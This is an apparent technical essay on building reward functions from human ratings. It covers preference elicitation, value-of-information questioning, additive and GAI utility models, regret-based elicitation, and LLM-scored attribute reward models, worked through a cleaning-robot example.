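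Pavse and Hanna (2022), in *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction*, use the same kind of weighted average when they merge many states of a simulated world into one. They then assume that all the merged states have the same reward, so the weights don't matter. A report that included the cat would bring the robot's table close to meeting that assumption.

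Their work also shows the benefit of leaving out irrelevant details. In one task, an ant-like robot crosses a U-shaped maze. Its state consists of 29 numbers, including the angles of its limbs, but the reward depends only on its position. Any successful policy has to follow roughly the same path, but two policies will almost never put the limbs in the same arrangement. Removing the limb angles therefore makes data from one policy much more useful for judging another.

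If the robot's behaviour changes, the designer can sometimes correct the old averages by reweighting them. *Abstract Reward Processes* (2024) proves that suitably weighted averages converge to those the new policy would produce. Suppose the robot shuts the cat out by closing the balcony door. The old policy does this in 20% of sessions and a new one would do it in 50%, with no effect on the cleaning. Each session with the door closed gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The new average for the cell is

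0.2 × 2.5 × 40 + 0.8 × 0.625 × 90 = 65,

which is correct. The designer needs a log of the robot's actions for this, but the report doesn't have to mention the cat. The weights make the average noisier, so that 100 old ratings are worth about 64 new ones. They also can't help if the new policy does something the old one never did, because there are no ratings to reweight. Pavse and Hanna likewise have to assume that the data includes every state and action the new policy would reach.

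### Choosing the sampling policy

The simplest choice is to let the robot behave as it normally does. The weights are then right for the robot's current behavior, and the trials also clean the user's floor. But the robot will seldom reach some cells of the table, and the effects of factors that always occur together can't be separated, as when the robot shuts the cat out every time it cleans well.

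Random actions break such links and reach more kinds of situation. They are practical in a simulator but less so in a flat, where a robot moving at random would rarely finish a floor and might do a lot of damage. The cell averages would also reflect accidents that a competent robot never has.

A third option is to vary the robot's behaviour on purpose. The designer could set the robot's speed and route by a schedule and leave the balcony door open in a randomly chosen half of the sessions. This gives the best evidence about what the user dislikes, but the mix of conditions within each cell now depends on the designer's choices. Because the designer chose the probabilities, they can reweight the results to restore a realistic mix.

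It is better to use both methods than to pick one. Most sessions can follow the robot's normal behaviour and a smaller number the schedule, with a label on each record to show which it followed. The labels also let us test for hidden factors. Suppose 60 normal sessions in the clean, unbroken cell average 80, and 60 scheduled ones average 65. The standard error of the difference is about 4.2, so a gap of 15 is very unlikely to be chance, and something outside the report must differ between the two groups.

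### Asking only what could change the decision

A question is worth asking if the answer might lead to a better decision. Its value of information is the expected utility of the best decision after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected utility of the best decision now.

Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, give an example in which a home energy system can offer a neighbour one of two deals on behalf of its owner, Alice. Suppose the neighbour would accept either deal. The first is worth 0.7 to Alice. The second is worth somewhere between 0.5 and 1, with every value equally likely, so it averages 0.75 and is the better choice for now. The system could ask Alice whether the second deal is worth more than 0.75:

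- If she says yes, it is worth 0.875 on average, and the system still offers it.
- If she says no, it is worth 0.625 on average, and the system switches to the first deal, worth 0.7.

The two answers are equally likely, so the expected utility after asking is (0.875 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7875, and the question is worth 0.0375. The system should ask only if bothering Alice reduces her utility by less than 0.0375. If the first deal were worth 0.6, the system would offer the second one whatever she said, so the question would be worth nothing.

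A question can have an uncertain answer and still not be useful. *BED-LLM* (2025) gives the example of asking about ice cream to learn someone's taste in films. The answer is hard to predict, but it doesn't help with choosing a film. Baarslag and Kaisers simulated negotiations in which the user always answered truthfully. Whatever the penalty for asking a question, their method did better than agents that chose questions to reduce uncertainty about the user's utilities.

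### Prenatal testing: a worked method

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applies the value of information to decisions about prenatal testing. A pregnant woman can have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, or neither, and may then have to decide whether to end the pregnancy. Both tests increase the risk of miscarriage. The more accurate one is available earlier but is riskier. The model has 108 possible outcomes, too many to ask about one by one.

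The method works as follows:

1. Start with a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from other women's answers.
2. Find the best strategy using the average utility of each outcome. The averages are enough because a strategy's expected utility is a weighted sum of the outcomes' utilities.
3. Estimate the expected loss from stopping now. To do this, draw many utility functions from the distribution, find the best strategy for each, and average how much worse the current recommendation would be. If the result is below a chosen threshold, stop and recommend the strategy.
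4. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information. Each one asks whether the woman would prefer some outcome to a standard gamble with probability p of the best one.
5. Update the distribution by ruling out the utility functions that conflict with the answer, and return to step 2.

Step 4 allows infinitely many values of p, but only a few need checking. If the utilities of all but one outcome are held fixed, each strategy's expected utility plots as a straight line against the utility of the remaining outcome. The best strategy changes only where two of these lines cross, and Chajewska and colleagues prove that the most valuable p is always at one of those crossings.

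An ordinary standard-gamble interview keeps adjusting p for the same outcome until the person is indifferent. This method may switch to a different outcome after one answer. Its questions were also easier, because p was on average 0.21 away from the point of indifference, and people make most of their mistakes near that point.

The researchers had utility functions from 51 pregnant women, with utilities ranging from 0 to 1. They repeatedly estimated the distribution from four-fifths of these functions and tested the method on the rest, for mothers of different ages and with two stopping thresholds.

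| Threshold | Average number of questions | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| Stricter | 5.9–9.0 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

Needing so few questions for 108 outcomes is impressive, and the method usually overestimated the remaining loss, which made it unlikely to stop too early. But the threshold limits only the expected loss. With the looser threshold, at least one woman would have received a recommendation with a utility loss of more than a quarter of the distance between the best and worst outcomes. The method also treats every answer as correct, and 51 records were too few to learn how the utilities of different outcomes are related.

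### Planning several questions ahead

Chajewska and colleagues consider one question at a time. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) shows how this can go wrong. In its example, six outcomes form a ring, and the user loves two neighbouring ones (worth about 0.95 each) and dislikes the other four (about 0.05 each). The system doesn't know which pair that is. It can choose any neighbouring pair and get one of the two outcomes at random, or take a safe seventh outcome worth about 0.75.

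Suppose the system asks about one outcome and learns that the user loves it. Two pairs are still possible. If the system bets on one of them, it has an even chance of being right and getting 0.95. If it is wrong, it gets 0.5 on average, because the two pairs share one outcome. The bet is worth 0.725, less than the safe 0.75. No single answer can change the decision, so the one-step method assigns every question a value of zero and asks nothing. Yet two or three questions would identify the pair and raise the user's utility by 0.2, which makes them well worth asking even after deducting 0.02 per question, as Boutilier does.

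Boutilier's solution is to treat the whole interview as one problem. At each point, the system either makes its final decision or accepts a penalty for asking another question. The value of asking includes the value of all the questions that might follow, and the calculation allows for wrong answers (3% of them in this example). This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) whose hidden state is the user's utility function. Solving it exactly is impractical, so Boutilier used approximations. The results were preliminary, and the system often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, which he blamed on how rough the approximations were.

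More than twenty years later, *Model-Free Preference Elicitation* (Martin, Boutilier and colleagues, 2024) replaced the explicit probability distribution with neural networks. One network predicts the user's next answer from the conversation so far, and another predicts how much the user will like the final recommendation. The system uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of questions and answers. For each question, the search stores a count and an average value, and updates them with the same running-average rule as the reward table.

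The researchers tested this on film and music recommendations, asking up to ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user liked a certain genre. The new method did as well as or better than the older kind and was usually faster. All the users were simulated, and the training data came from randomly chosen questions. The researchers note that a real system's records would cover fewer of the possible questions. The method also needs records from many users, which the designer of a table for one household won't have.

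Language models can supply the missing probabilities. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a model estimate what the user might want, propose some questions and predict the answers. The model asks the question with the highest value after subtracting the value of the user's time, and acts when no question has a positive net value. Across tasks that included guessing animals, diagnosing diseases and booking flights, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The designer still has to set how much a correct result is worth relative to the user's time. In these tests, a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess.

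### When to stop collecting ratings

Chajewska and colleagues' stopping rule also works for ratings. Suppose the robot's designer is choosing between the fast policy and the slower one, and has five ratings in each of the three cells that matter. The averages are 80, 50 and 20, which put the slower policy ahead by 3 points. With the spreads given earlier, the standard error of that lead is about 1.2. The chance that the fast policy is really better is roughly 1 in 140, and the expected loss from choosing the slower one is about 0.003 points. Fifteen ratings are enough for this decision, although estimating the clean, unbroken cell alone to within 5 points would take 66.

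Training an agent is a harder case because it involves choosing among a huge number of policies, some of which nobody has thought of. A cell that doesn't matter for the two policies being compared now may matter a great deal for the one that training produces. The designer should therefore calculate the expected loss over a wide range of policies and set aside some ratings for cells that currently seem irrelevant. Those ratings also correct chance errors in earlier ones. If a cell's first few ratings happen to be too low, the policies that lead there will look poor, and a designer who collects ratings only for promising policies may never discover the mistake.

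## Replacing the table with a fitted function

A reward table becomes impractical when the report is detailed. Nine attributes with four levels each give 4⁹ = 262,144 cells. At 79 ratings per cell, the number calculated earlier, the user would have to rate about 20.7 million sessions, which would take nearly 57,000 years at one a day. A model that adds up a separate contribution from each attribute has only 28 parameters (numbers to estimate): one starting value and 27 differences between levels, three for each attribute.

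The simplest fitted reward model is a formula whose parameters a computer adjusts until its outputs are as close as possible to the ratings. If the computer minimises the squared error, it still estimates the conditional expected utility, which *Modeling Basics* (Tibshirani and Wasserman, 2015) calls the true regression function. A formula can't match every pattern of cell averages, as a table can, but each rating helps to estimate the reward for many cells at once.

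### Additive models

An additive model gives every level of every attribute a number and adds them up:

r(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

Boutilier's *CSC2534 Lecture3* (2014) calculates a car's utility as a weighted sum of its attribute scores, with a weight of 0.2 for colour, 0.3 for body style and 0.5 for engine power. A red two-door car scores 1 for colour, 1 for body style and 0.7 for its 280-horsepower engine, so its utility is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. The buyer has to supply only ten scores and three weights to cover all 36 possible cars.

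For the cleaning robot, the best additive fit to the four cell averages starts at 8.75, adds 17.5 if the floor is clean and adds 47.5 if nothing is broken:

| Floor clean | Something broken | Average rating | Additive model | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 80 | 73.75 | −6.25 |
| no | no | 50 | 56.25 | +6.25 |
| yes | yes | 20 | 26.25 | +6.25 |
| no | yes | 15 | 8.75 | −6.25 |

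Every cell is wrong by 6.25 points. A clean floor is worth 30 extra points when nothing is broken and 5 when something is, but the model has to use one number for both cases, so it uses the midpoint, 17.5.

This fit weights the four cells equally. If the designer fits the model to the individual ratings instead, common cells get more weight. With the frequencies assumed earlier (60%, 20%, 10% and 10%), the predictions become 78.4, 54.7, 29.4 and 5.6. The prediction for the clean, unbroken cell is now only 1.6 points off, but those for both cells with breakages are off by 9.4.

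Errors of this size may not affect a decision. Under the model in the table, the fast policy scores 62.5 and the slower one 66.75, so the robot would still choose the slower policy, as it would with the true averages. But the errors would matter if the robot had just smashed a vase and could finish the floor only by vacuuming late at night, which would lower the user's utility by 10 points. The model predicts that a clean floor would add 17.5 points, so the robot would carry on, although the clean floor would actually add only 5.

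### Testing whether utilities add up

An additive model can represent a person's utilities exactly only if the person cares how likely each level of each attribute is, but not which levels occur together. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) gives the example of someone who values being healthy and wealthy at 5, healthy but poor at 2, wealthy but ill at 1, and poor and ill at 0. If all four outcomes are equally likely, the expected utility is 2, but an even chance of having both health and wealth or neither has an expected utility of 2.5. Both gambles give a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, so an additive model would have to value them equally.

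The designer can offer the robot's user a similar choice:

- an even chance of a clean, unbroken flat or a dirty, broken one, worth (80 + 15)/2 = 47.5
- an even chance of a dirty, unbroken flat or a clean, broken one, worth (50 + 20)/2 = 35

Again the two gambles give each attribute the same probabilities. A user who clearly prefers one of them does not have additive utilities.

The ratings can also test whether utilities add up. If they do, a clean floor is worth the same with or without a breakage, so (80 − 50) − (20 − 15) should be zero. Here it is 25. With 20 ratings in each cell and the variances given earlier, the standard error is 5, so the interaction is very unlikely to be due to chance. Unlike the gamble test, this test requires ratings that rise linearly with utility, because a curved scale can create or conceal an interaction.

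Real preferences often fail such tests. Chajewska and Koller (2013) report in *Utilities as Random Variables* that earlier researchers searched databases of people's utilities for simple additive patterns and rarely found them.

Wrongly assuming additivity can also make a bad plan look good. If utilities are additive, a plan that does better than another on each attribute separately is better overall. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 2013) gives an example where this fails because utility is the product of two scores. The first plan scores either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, with equal probability, so each score averages 1/2. The second plan does the same half the time and otherwise scores 1/3 on both, so each score averages 5/12. The first plan's utility is always zero, while the second plan's averages 1/18.

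### Letting some attributes interact

Utility independence is a weaker assumption. An attribute is utility independent if the user's preferences among gambles on it don't depend on the levels of the other attributes. Both of the robot's attributes are utility independent, because the user always prefers a clean floor to a dirty one and an unbroken flat to a broken one. Distance from the stove lacks this property because it matters only when the stove is hot.

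When every attribute is utility independent of the rest, Ha and Haddawy explain, utility has a "multilinear" form. It is a weighted sum of the attributes' scores and of the products of those scores. For two attributes it is

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₁₂u₁u₂.

We can rescale the robot's table to run from 0 (dirty and broken) to 1 (clean and unbroken). A clean floor alone is worth 5/65 = 0.08, an unbroken flat alone is worth 35/65 = 0.54, and having both adds another 25/65 = 0.38. These three weights reproduce the table exactly. But the number of weights roughly doubles with each new attribute, and nine attributes need 511.

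If every group of attributes is also utility independent of the rest, the formula is either additive or "multiplicative":

1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) … (1 + kkₙuₙ).

For nine four-level attributes, this formula has 29 parameters, one more than the additive model. The extra parameter, k, determines how all the attributes interact. If k is positive, improvements in any two attributes are worth more together than separately, and if it is negative, they are worth less. Because the same k applies to every pair, the formula cannot describe a user for whom some pairs reinforce each other and others are substitutes.

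Generalised additive independence (GAI) lets the designer choose which attributes interact. Utility is a sum of small tables, each covering a group of attributes, and the groups can overlap. In the nine-attribute report, letting cleanliness and breakage interact adds 3 × 3 = 9 parameters, for a total of 37. The test is again whether the user is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities to every combination of levels within each group.

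A fitted function can take much less work than a table. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* describes a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and 61,917,364,224 combinations. A function defined over 13 groups of at most five attributes needs 378 parameters.

Bacchus and Grove represent interactions as a graph, with a dot for each attribute and lines between the dots. Suppose the user minds noise and wet floors only when at home. Noise and wetness are then each joined to "user at home" but not to each other, and the reward has the form

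f(noise, at home) + g(wet floor, at home).

Once we know whether the user is at home, the effects of noise and wetness add up. Bacchus and Grove prove that every utility function has a graph that shows exactly which attributes are independent in this sense.

Overlapping groups make the individual numbers harder to interpret. The designer could add 10 to every entry in f where the user is at home and subtract 10 from the matching entries in g without changing any prediction. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* avoids this ambiguity by giving every attribute a default level. To value one group, the system asks about that group's attributes while the outside attributes that share another group with any of them stay at their defaults. The user can ignore all other attributes, except in a few questions about complete outcomes, which put the groups on a common scale.

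In simulations of the car-rental problem, choosing questions by their value of information cut the initial error by at least half within 50 yes-or-no questions. Random questions cut it by 20% at best, even after 100. The simulations assumed that the groups were known, and the paper lists finding them as a priority for future work.

### Finding the interactions

A designer can first ask the user which attributes affect one another's importance, then test the likely pairs with ratings. Searching automatically through all possible groups of attributes takes more data. Chajewska and Koller ran such a search on records from 51 women who had valued 22 outcomes of prenatal testing. Their method sorts people into types and finds a separate set of interactions for each type. The best models had three types with different interactions. Some of these were easy to understand, such as the interaction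 between losing the pregnancy and the chance of a future pregnancy.

Chajewska and Koller warn that 51 women are too few to establish the true structure. In their simulations with only 12 outcomes and one type of person, the method needed the utilities of 100 to 750 people to find a moderately complex structure. With two types, it needed 1,000 to 5,000 people and still sometimes got one attribute wrong.

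The designer of one household's robot won't have data from thousands of people, so it is safer to start with the additive model and add an interaction only if it improves predictions of ratings not used in the fit. *Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making* (Herin, Perny and Sokolovska, 2024) presents a method that automates the search for interactions and favours models with few groups of interacting attributes. Chajewska and Koller also recommend asking each new user a few questions whose answers the model should already be able to predict.

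### Decision trees and neural networks

A decision tree starts with one check on the report, and each result leads to another check or to a final value. The robot's tree could first check whether anything broke. If something did, the reward is 17.5. If not, the tree checks the floor and gives 80 for clean or 50 for dirty. The tree has three values and the additive model has three parameters, but the tree matches the table exactly where nothing broke and is off by only 2.5 points where something did.

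The tree works well here because cleanliness hardly matters after a breakage. It works poorly when many attributes each make a small, separate contribution to utility. If nine yes-or-no attributes have additive effects, an exact tree needs 512 final values, while an additive model needs ten parameters.

A neural network adds up weighted inputs, passes the sums through simple non-linear functions and combines the results. Writing C = 1 for a clean floor and W = 1 for an unbroken flat (0 otherwise), a tiny network can compute

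r = 15 + 5C + 35W + 25 × max(0, C + W − 1).

The last term is 25 when the floor is clean and nothing is broken, and 0 otherwise, so the network reproduces all four averages. With more of these "hidden units", a network can learn complicated interactions that nobody listed in advance. But even a small network for the nine-attribute report, with 27 inputs and 32 hidden units, has 929 parameters. It is hard to tell from them which interactions the network has learned.

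### When a biased fit is better

The additive model's error of 6.25 points is bias, because more ratings would not remove it. An estimate can also be wrong because of chance differences between ratings, and the size of that error is its variance. *ESL ch7*, a set of notes on a statistics textbook, gives the expected squared error in predicting a new rating as

noise + bias² + variance.

The noise is the spread of ratings within a cell, and it affects every model equally. If a model is linear in its parameters and fitted by least squares, the variance of its predictions averages pσ²/N over the rated situations, where p is the number of parameters, σ² is the noise variance and N is the number of ratings.

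Suppose the user rates 2,000 sessions with nine-attribute reports, and the noise variance is 125, the average for the robot's four cells.

| Model | Parameters | Typical chance error |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 28 | 1.3 points |
| Additive, plus one interacting pair | 37 | 1.5 points |
| Additive, plus all 36 interacting pairs | 352 | 4.7 points |

Adding the interaction between one pair of attributes is worthwhile if it removes a typical bias of more than about 0.75 points. The interaction between cleanliness and breakage would probably remove well over that. To be worth adding, the other 35 pairs would together have to remove about 4.4 points. A full table isn't feasible, because 2,000 ratings would leave more than 99% of its cells empty.

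If the additive model were typically off by 6.25 points, the table would become more accurate than the model at about 3.2 ratings per cell, or 840,000 ratings in total. With only the robot's two original attributes, the table is more accurate as soon as each cell has one rating. At that point, its average squared error is 125, compared with 39 + 94 = 133 for the additive model.

More flexible models reduce bias but increase variance, so as a model becomes more complex, its error on new data usually falls and then rises. Slides from a University of Washington course describe this as a U shape. A designer can find the complexity with the lowest error by fitting several models to most of the ratings and comparing their errors on the rest. This comparison is fairly reliable with a few thousand ratings, but with only 50, a simple model is safer.

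The number of ratings needed also depends on how many attributes matter. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) studies methods that assume only a few do. These methods would suit a user who cares about only three of the nine attributes, but they could erase a small effect that the user does care about.

### Table or function?

| | Table | Fitted function |
|---|---|---|
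| Ratings needed | Enough for every cell | Enough to estimate the parameters |
| Rare cells | Imprecise | More precise, but possibly biased |
| Unseen combinations | No estimate | An estimate that may be badly wrong |
| Inspection | Easy if the table is small | Easy for an additive model, hard for a network |
| Repair | Change one entry | A change usually affects many cells |
| Uncertainty | A standard error for each cell | A standard error that assumes the formula is right |

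A fitted function is most dangerous for combinations that never appeared in the trials. Suppose no trial produced both a clean floor and a breakage. An additive model fitted to the other three averages predicts 80 + 15 − 50 = 45 for this combination, but the true value is 20. An agent trained on this reward would be too willing to break things while cleaning, and agents that maximise a reward tend to find such errors. A table would leave the entry empty, which at least makes the lack of data obvious.

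Correcting one prediction of a fitted function can change others. With nine attributes of four levels each, every level occurs in 65,536 cells, so changing a level's contribution in an additive model changes the reward in all of those cells. Correcting a neural network usually means retraining it and then checking every important prediction again.

The standard errors of a fitted function can also understate how wrong its predictions are. As ratings accumulate, the standard errors of the robot's additive model shrink towards zero, but its predictions remain 6.25 points off. *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (2022) describes a more careful method for yes-or-no attributes. The method finds all the simplest models that fit the user's stated preferences, and predicts which of two options the user would prefer only if all the models agree. Otherwise, it reports that there is not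 enough information. A designer can apply the same idea informally by fitting several plausible models and asking for more ratings where they disagree.

A table is easier to check than a fitted function, but a reader still can't tell from an entry of 80 that the robot sometimes shuts the cat out, whether the average comes from two ratings or 200, or how the robot behaved during the trials. Each entry should come with the number of ratings, their spread and the name of the sampling policy. Even with this information, a table of 262,144 entries is too long for a person to read through.

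### Combining the two

The designer can combine the table with a fitted function by using the function's prediction as the prior mean in the shrinkage formula from the previous section.

The prior mean's weight, k, is then the variance of ratings within the cell divided by the variance of the true cell averages around the fitted values. In the robot's case, the second variance is 6.25², or about 39. Ratings in the clean, broken cell have a variance of 25, so k is 25/39 = 0.64. If the cell's only rating is 18, the estimate is (0.64 × 26.25 + 18)/1.64 = 21.2. With ten ratings that average 20, the estimate is 20.4. The clean, unbroken cell has noisier ratings, so its fitted value counts as about 11 ratings. An empty cell gets the fitted value, and its estimate moves toward the cell's own average as ratings accumulate.

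Very bad outcomes need separate rules, because the trials may contain no examples of them. For instance, the designer could set the reward to 0 whenever the robot leaves the front door open, whatever the fitted model predicts. This one rule covers all 65,536 table cells in which the door is left open. The user should check the value of 0 by answering gamble questions, and the designer should test the rule on a few invented reports.

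With a flat 0, the robot loses no further reward by smashing a vase once the door is open. The designer can avoid this by assigning a low range instead, such as 0 to 10, and using the fitted model to place each case within it.

### Asking only about rewards that affect the policy

Regan and Boutilier's regret-based method aims to find an optimal or near-optimal policy while asking the user to specify rewards as roughly as possible. It models the task as a Markov decision process, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Each entry r(s, a) in the reward table is the reward for taking action a in state s. The user starts by giving only an upper and a lower bound for each entry.

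As in the earlier car example, the method recommends the policy with the smallest maximum regret. A policy's maximum regret is the most it could fall short of the best policy under any rewards within the bounds. The user then answers a yes-or-no question about one of the entries, such as whether it is at least 25. The method uses the answer to tighten the bounds and repeats the calculation. It can stop when the maximum regret is small enough to accept.

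The choice between the robot's fast and slower policies is an example of this. As before, a, b and c are the values of the cells for clean and unbroken, dirty and unbroken, and clean but broken, and the fast policy's advantage over the slower one is 0.1a − 0.3b + 0.2c. Suppose the designer knows only that a is between 70 and 90, b between 30 and 60, and c between 0 and 50.

1. The fast policy could be better by up to 9 − 9 + 10 = 10 points, or worse by up to 18 − 7 − 0 = 11. The slower policy therefore has the smaller maximum regret, 10 points.
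2. Uncertainty about c contributes 0.2 × 50 = 10 points to the range of possible advantages, more than a or b does. The system asks whether c is at least 25. The user says no, and the slower policy's maximum regret falls to 5.
3. Uncertainty about b now matters most. The system asks whether b is at least 45. The user says yes, and the maximum regret falls to 9 − 13.5 + 5 = 0.5.

If half a point is acceptable, the system can stop after two questions. By then it has estimated b only to within 15 points and a only to within 20, and it has never asked about dirty, broken sessions.

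A limit on maximum regret is stricter than Chajewska and colleagues' limit on the expected loss. Maximum regret is the loss in the worst case within the bounds, however improbable that case is, so limiting it can lead to extra questions about very improbable combinations of rewards.

It is also harder to compute when there are many possible policies. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, speed up the calculation by considering only policies that would be best under some set of rewards within the bounds. There are usually still too many of these, so they keep a smaller selection and add and remove policies as they receive answers.

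Regret-based questions work well with additive models. *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) extends the method to rewards that are sums over attributes, so one answer about the value of a clean floor tightens the bounds on every cell with a clean floor. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas, 2012) develops similar questions for models with overlapping groups of attributes, to help people configure products or search product databases.

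For the cleaning robot, the bounds should come from ratings rather than direct questions about cells, because the user doesn't know how often the robot shuts the cat out. The designer can use each cell's 95% confidence interval as its bounds and collect more ratings where the uncertainty contributes most to the maximum regret. With 100 cells, about five intervals would probably miss the true average, so the result is no longer a guarantee. Wider intervals would reduce that number but require more ratings.

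## Systems that predict human ratings from machine-scored attributes

A language model can answer plain questions about a piece of writing, such as "Is this reply concise?", and a designer can add an attribute by writing another question. Several research teams have used such answers to predict people's judgments of chatbot responses. They fit functions instead of filling in tables, since even five attributes scored from 1 to 10 would give 100,000 cells.

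### Predicting each rater's satisfaction

*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the whole procedure. It predicts how satisfied a particular person will be with a conversation between a user and an IT help assistant.

The rubric, a list of questions or criteria for judging a piece of work, has nine questions about a conversation. Eight ask about attributes such as naturalness, conciseness and whether the assistant cites sources for its claims. The ninth asks for overall satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4. People answer all nine, and a language model (GPT-3.5) separately answers the same nine.

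For each question, the researchers record the probability that the model gives to every possible answer. The entry for conciseness might be 10% for a score of 2, 60% for 3 and 30% for 4. A small neural network then turns these probabilities, written x, into a prediction for rater a:

z₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ᵃ)[1; x])

z₂ = σ((W₂ + W₂ᵃ)[1; z₁])

p = softmax((V + Vᵃ)[1; z₂])

[1; x] is the list x with a 1 added at the front, σ is a simple non-linear function, and softmax turns the final numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The matrices W₁, W₂ and V are the same for all raters, while those marked a are specific to one rater, so the model can account for someone who is unusually generous or who cares more than others about citations.

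The output p gives a probability for each satisfaction score. If the probabilities for scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, the predicted rating is the probability-weighted mean of the scores, 2.8. Hashemi and colleagues use the mean because it minimises the expected squared error. The network therefore estimates a conditional expected rating, as a cell average does.

The training data came from 250 artificial conversations in which language models played both sides. Three people from a pool of 24 rated each conversation, which gave 741 usable sets of answers. Each person rated only 31 conversations on average, too few to train a separate network for each rater. The shared matrices instead let every prediction draw on everybody's ratings. The network first learned to predict people's answers to all nine questions and then trained further on satisfaction alone.

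For the final test, 13 of the raters chatted with real assistants and rated their own conversations, 223 in all. The error in this table is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error:

| Prediction | Error | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The same number for every conversation | 0.82 | – |
| GPT-3.5's own satisfaction score | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| GPT-3.5's satisfaction score, adjusted for each rater | 0.78 | 0.21 |
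| LLM-Rubric | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| The same network, also given the rater's own answers about the eight attributes | 0.29 | 0.72 |

Asking GPT-3.5 directly how satisfied the user would be was worse than always guessing the average. Adding the eight attributes roughly halved the error.

The errors and correlations in the two columns are hard to reconcile. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.82, predictions that correlate with them at 0.35 must have an error of at least 0.82 × √(1 − 0.35²) = 0.77. An error of 0.42 would need a correlation of at least 0.86. Hashemi and colleagues say that their method explains about three quarters of the variance in ratings, but a correlation of 0.35 implies 12% at most. They may have calculated the correlations separately for each rater, which could explain some of the gap. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the size of the errors, because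 LLM-Rubric beats the simpler methods on both measures.

The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the rater-specific matrices, the error rose from 0.42 to 0.60, the largest increase. Without the question about whether claims had citations, it rose to 0.57. Removing the question about redundancy made no difference, because GPT-3.5's redundancy scores had almost no correlation with people's (0.03). This result therefore doesn't show that people tolerate repetition.

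The last row of the table suggests that more accurate reports would help a lot. It may exaggerate the benefit, because people answered the eight attribute questions just before giving their overall rating and probably tried to be consistent. This order is one departure from the procedure, in which the user should rate first.

Another difference is that Hashemi and colleagues never trained an agent on the predictions. They suggest the predicted rating could serve as a reward, but warn that texts written to score well on it may no longer resemble the texts people rated. They also advise against making user satisfaction the only goal, since a user can be satisfied with false information.

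The network did reasonably well with only a fifth of the training data, or about six conversations per rater, and improved little once it had most of the 741 conversations.

### Weighing attributes by people's choices

An earlier system uses a much simpler formula. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, have a language model score each response from 1 to 10 on 13 attributes, including helpfulness, factual accuracy, readability, level of detail and bias. Length is a fourteenth. After rescaling every attribute to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they calculate the reward for a response y as a weighted sum:

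R(y) = λ₁r₁(y) + λ₂r₂(y) + … + λ₁₄r₁₄(y).

Logistic regression finds the weights that best predict which of two responses people chose, using the Bradley–Terry model with its rationality coefficient set to 1.

When GPT-3.5 scored the attributes of chatbot responses, the three largest weights were 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for detail and 0.187 for factual accuracy. If one response scores a standard deviation higher than another on all three and the same on everything else, its reward is 0.668 higher, and the model predicts that people will choose it 66% of the time.

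Unlike the procedure, this uses choices instead of ratings, so the result may not rank responses by expected utility when there are hidden factors. The formula is also additive, so it can't represent extra detail as worthless when the details are wrong.

The weights need careful interpretation because they can depend on which model scores the attributes. When Go and colleagues refitted their model to the same kind of data, using a smaller language model, Flan-T5, to score the attributes, the weight on readability changed from +0.184 to −0.120. People's tastes presumably hadn't changed, so the likely reasons are that the two language models score readability differently and that readability overlaps with other attributes, such as being easy to understand. When attributes overlap, regression can move weight from one to another with little effect on the predictions.

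Go and colleagues compared their approach with a standard preference model, a version of Flan-T5 fine-tuned to compute a reward directly from the text. They used one dataset of chatbot responses and one of online forum replies. In each test, a language model wrote n responses to a question, and a reward model picked the one with the highest reward. A larger n makes the test harder for the reward model, because the responses are more likely to include one that it overrates enough to pick.

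To test robustness, the researchers trained two reward models of the same kind on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, then used one to pick responses and the other to score them. As n rose towards 256, the two models' scores diverged for standard models but stayed much closer for compositional models, whose scores were stable with about 500 comparisons. A model with 14 weights can fit little of the noise in a single dataset.

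Testing for over-optimisation required known true preferences, so the researchers used an existing reward model as a substitute for them and to label the comparisons used to train the other models. They then checked whether responses with higher learned rewards also had higher true rewards as n increased. For the compositional model with Flan-T5, the rank correlation between the average learned and true rewards was 0.93 on both datasets. For the standard model, it was 0.67 on the chatbot data and 0.06 on the forum data. The GPT-3.5 version scored at least 0.98, but its test was easier because it chose from at most 16 responses.

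Finally, Claude 2, another language model, compared each reward model's pick from 16 responses with a random one:

| Reward model | Win rate, chatbot data | Win rate, forum data |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 | 81% | 67% |
| Compositional, Flan-T5 | 74% | 58% |
| Standard, Flan-T5 | 59% | 56% |

The difference between the two Flan-T5 models is convincing on the chatbot data but could be due to chance on the forum data. Most of the difference didn't depend on combining attributes, since Flan-T5's helpfulness score alone achieved a win rate of 71% on the chatbot data. No people judged the selected responses, so the results show only how well the methods did with other models as judges.

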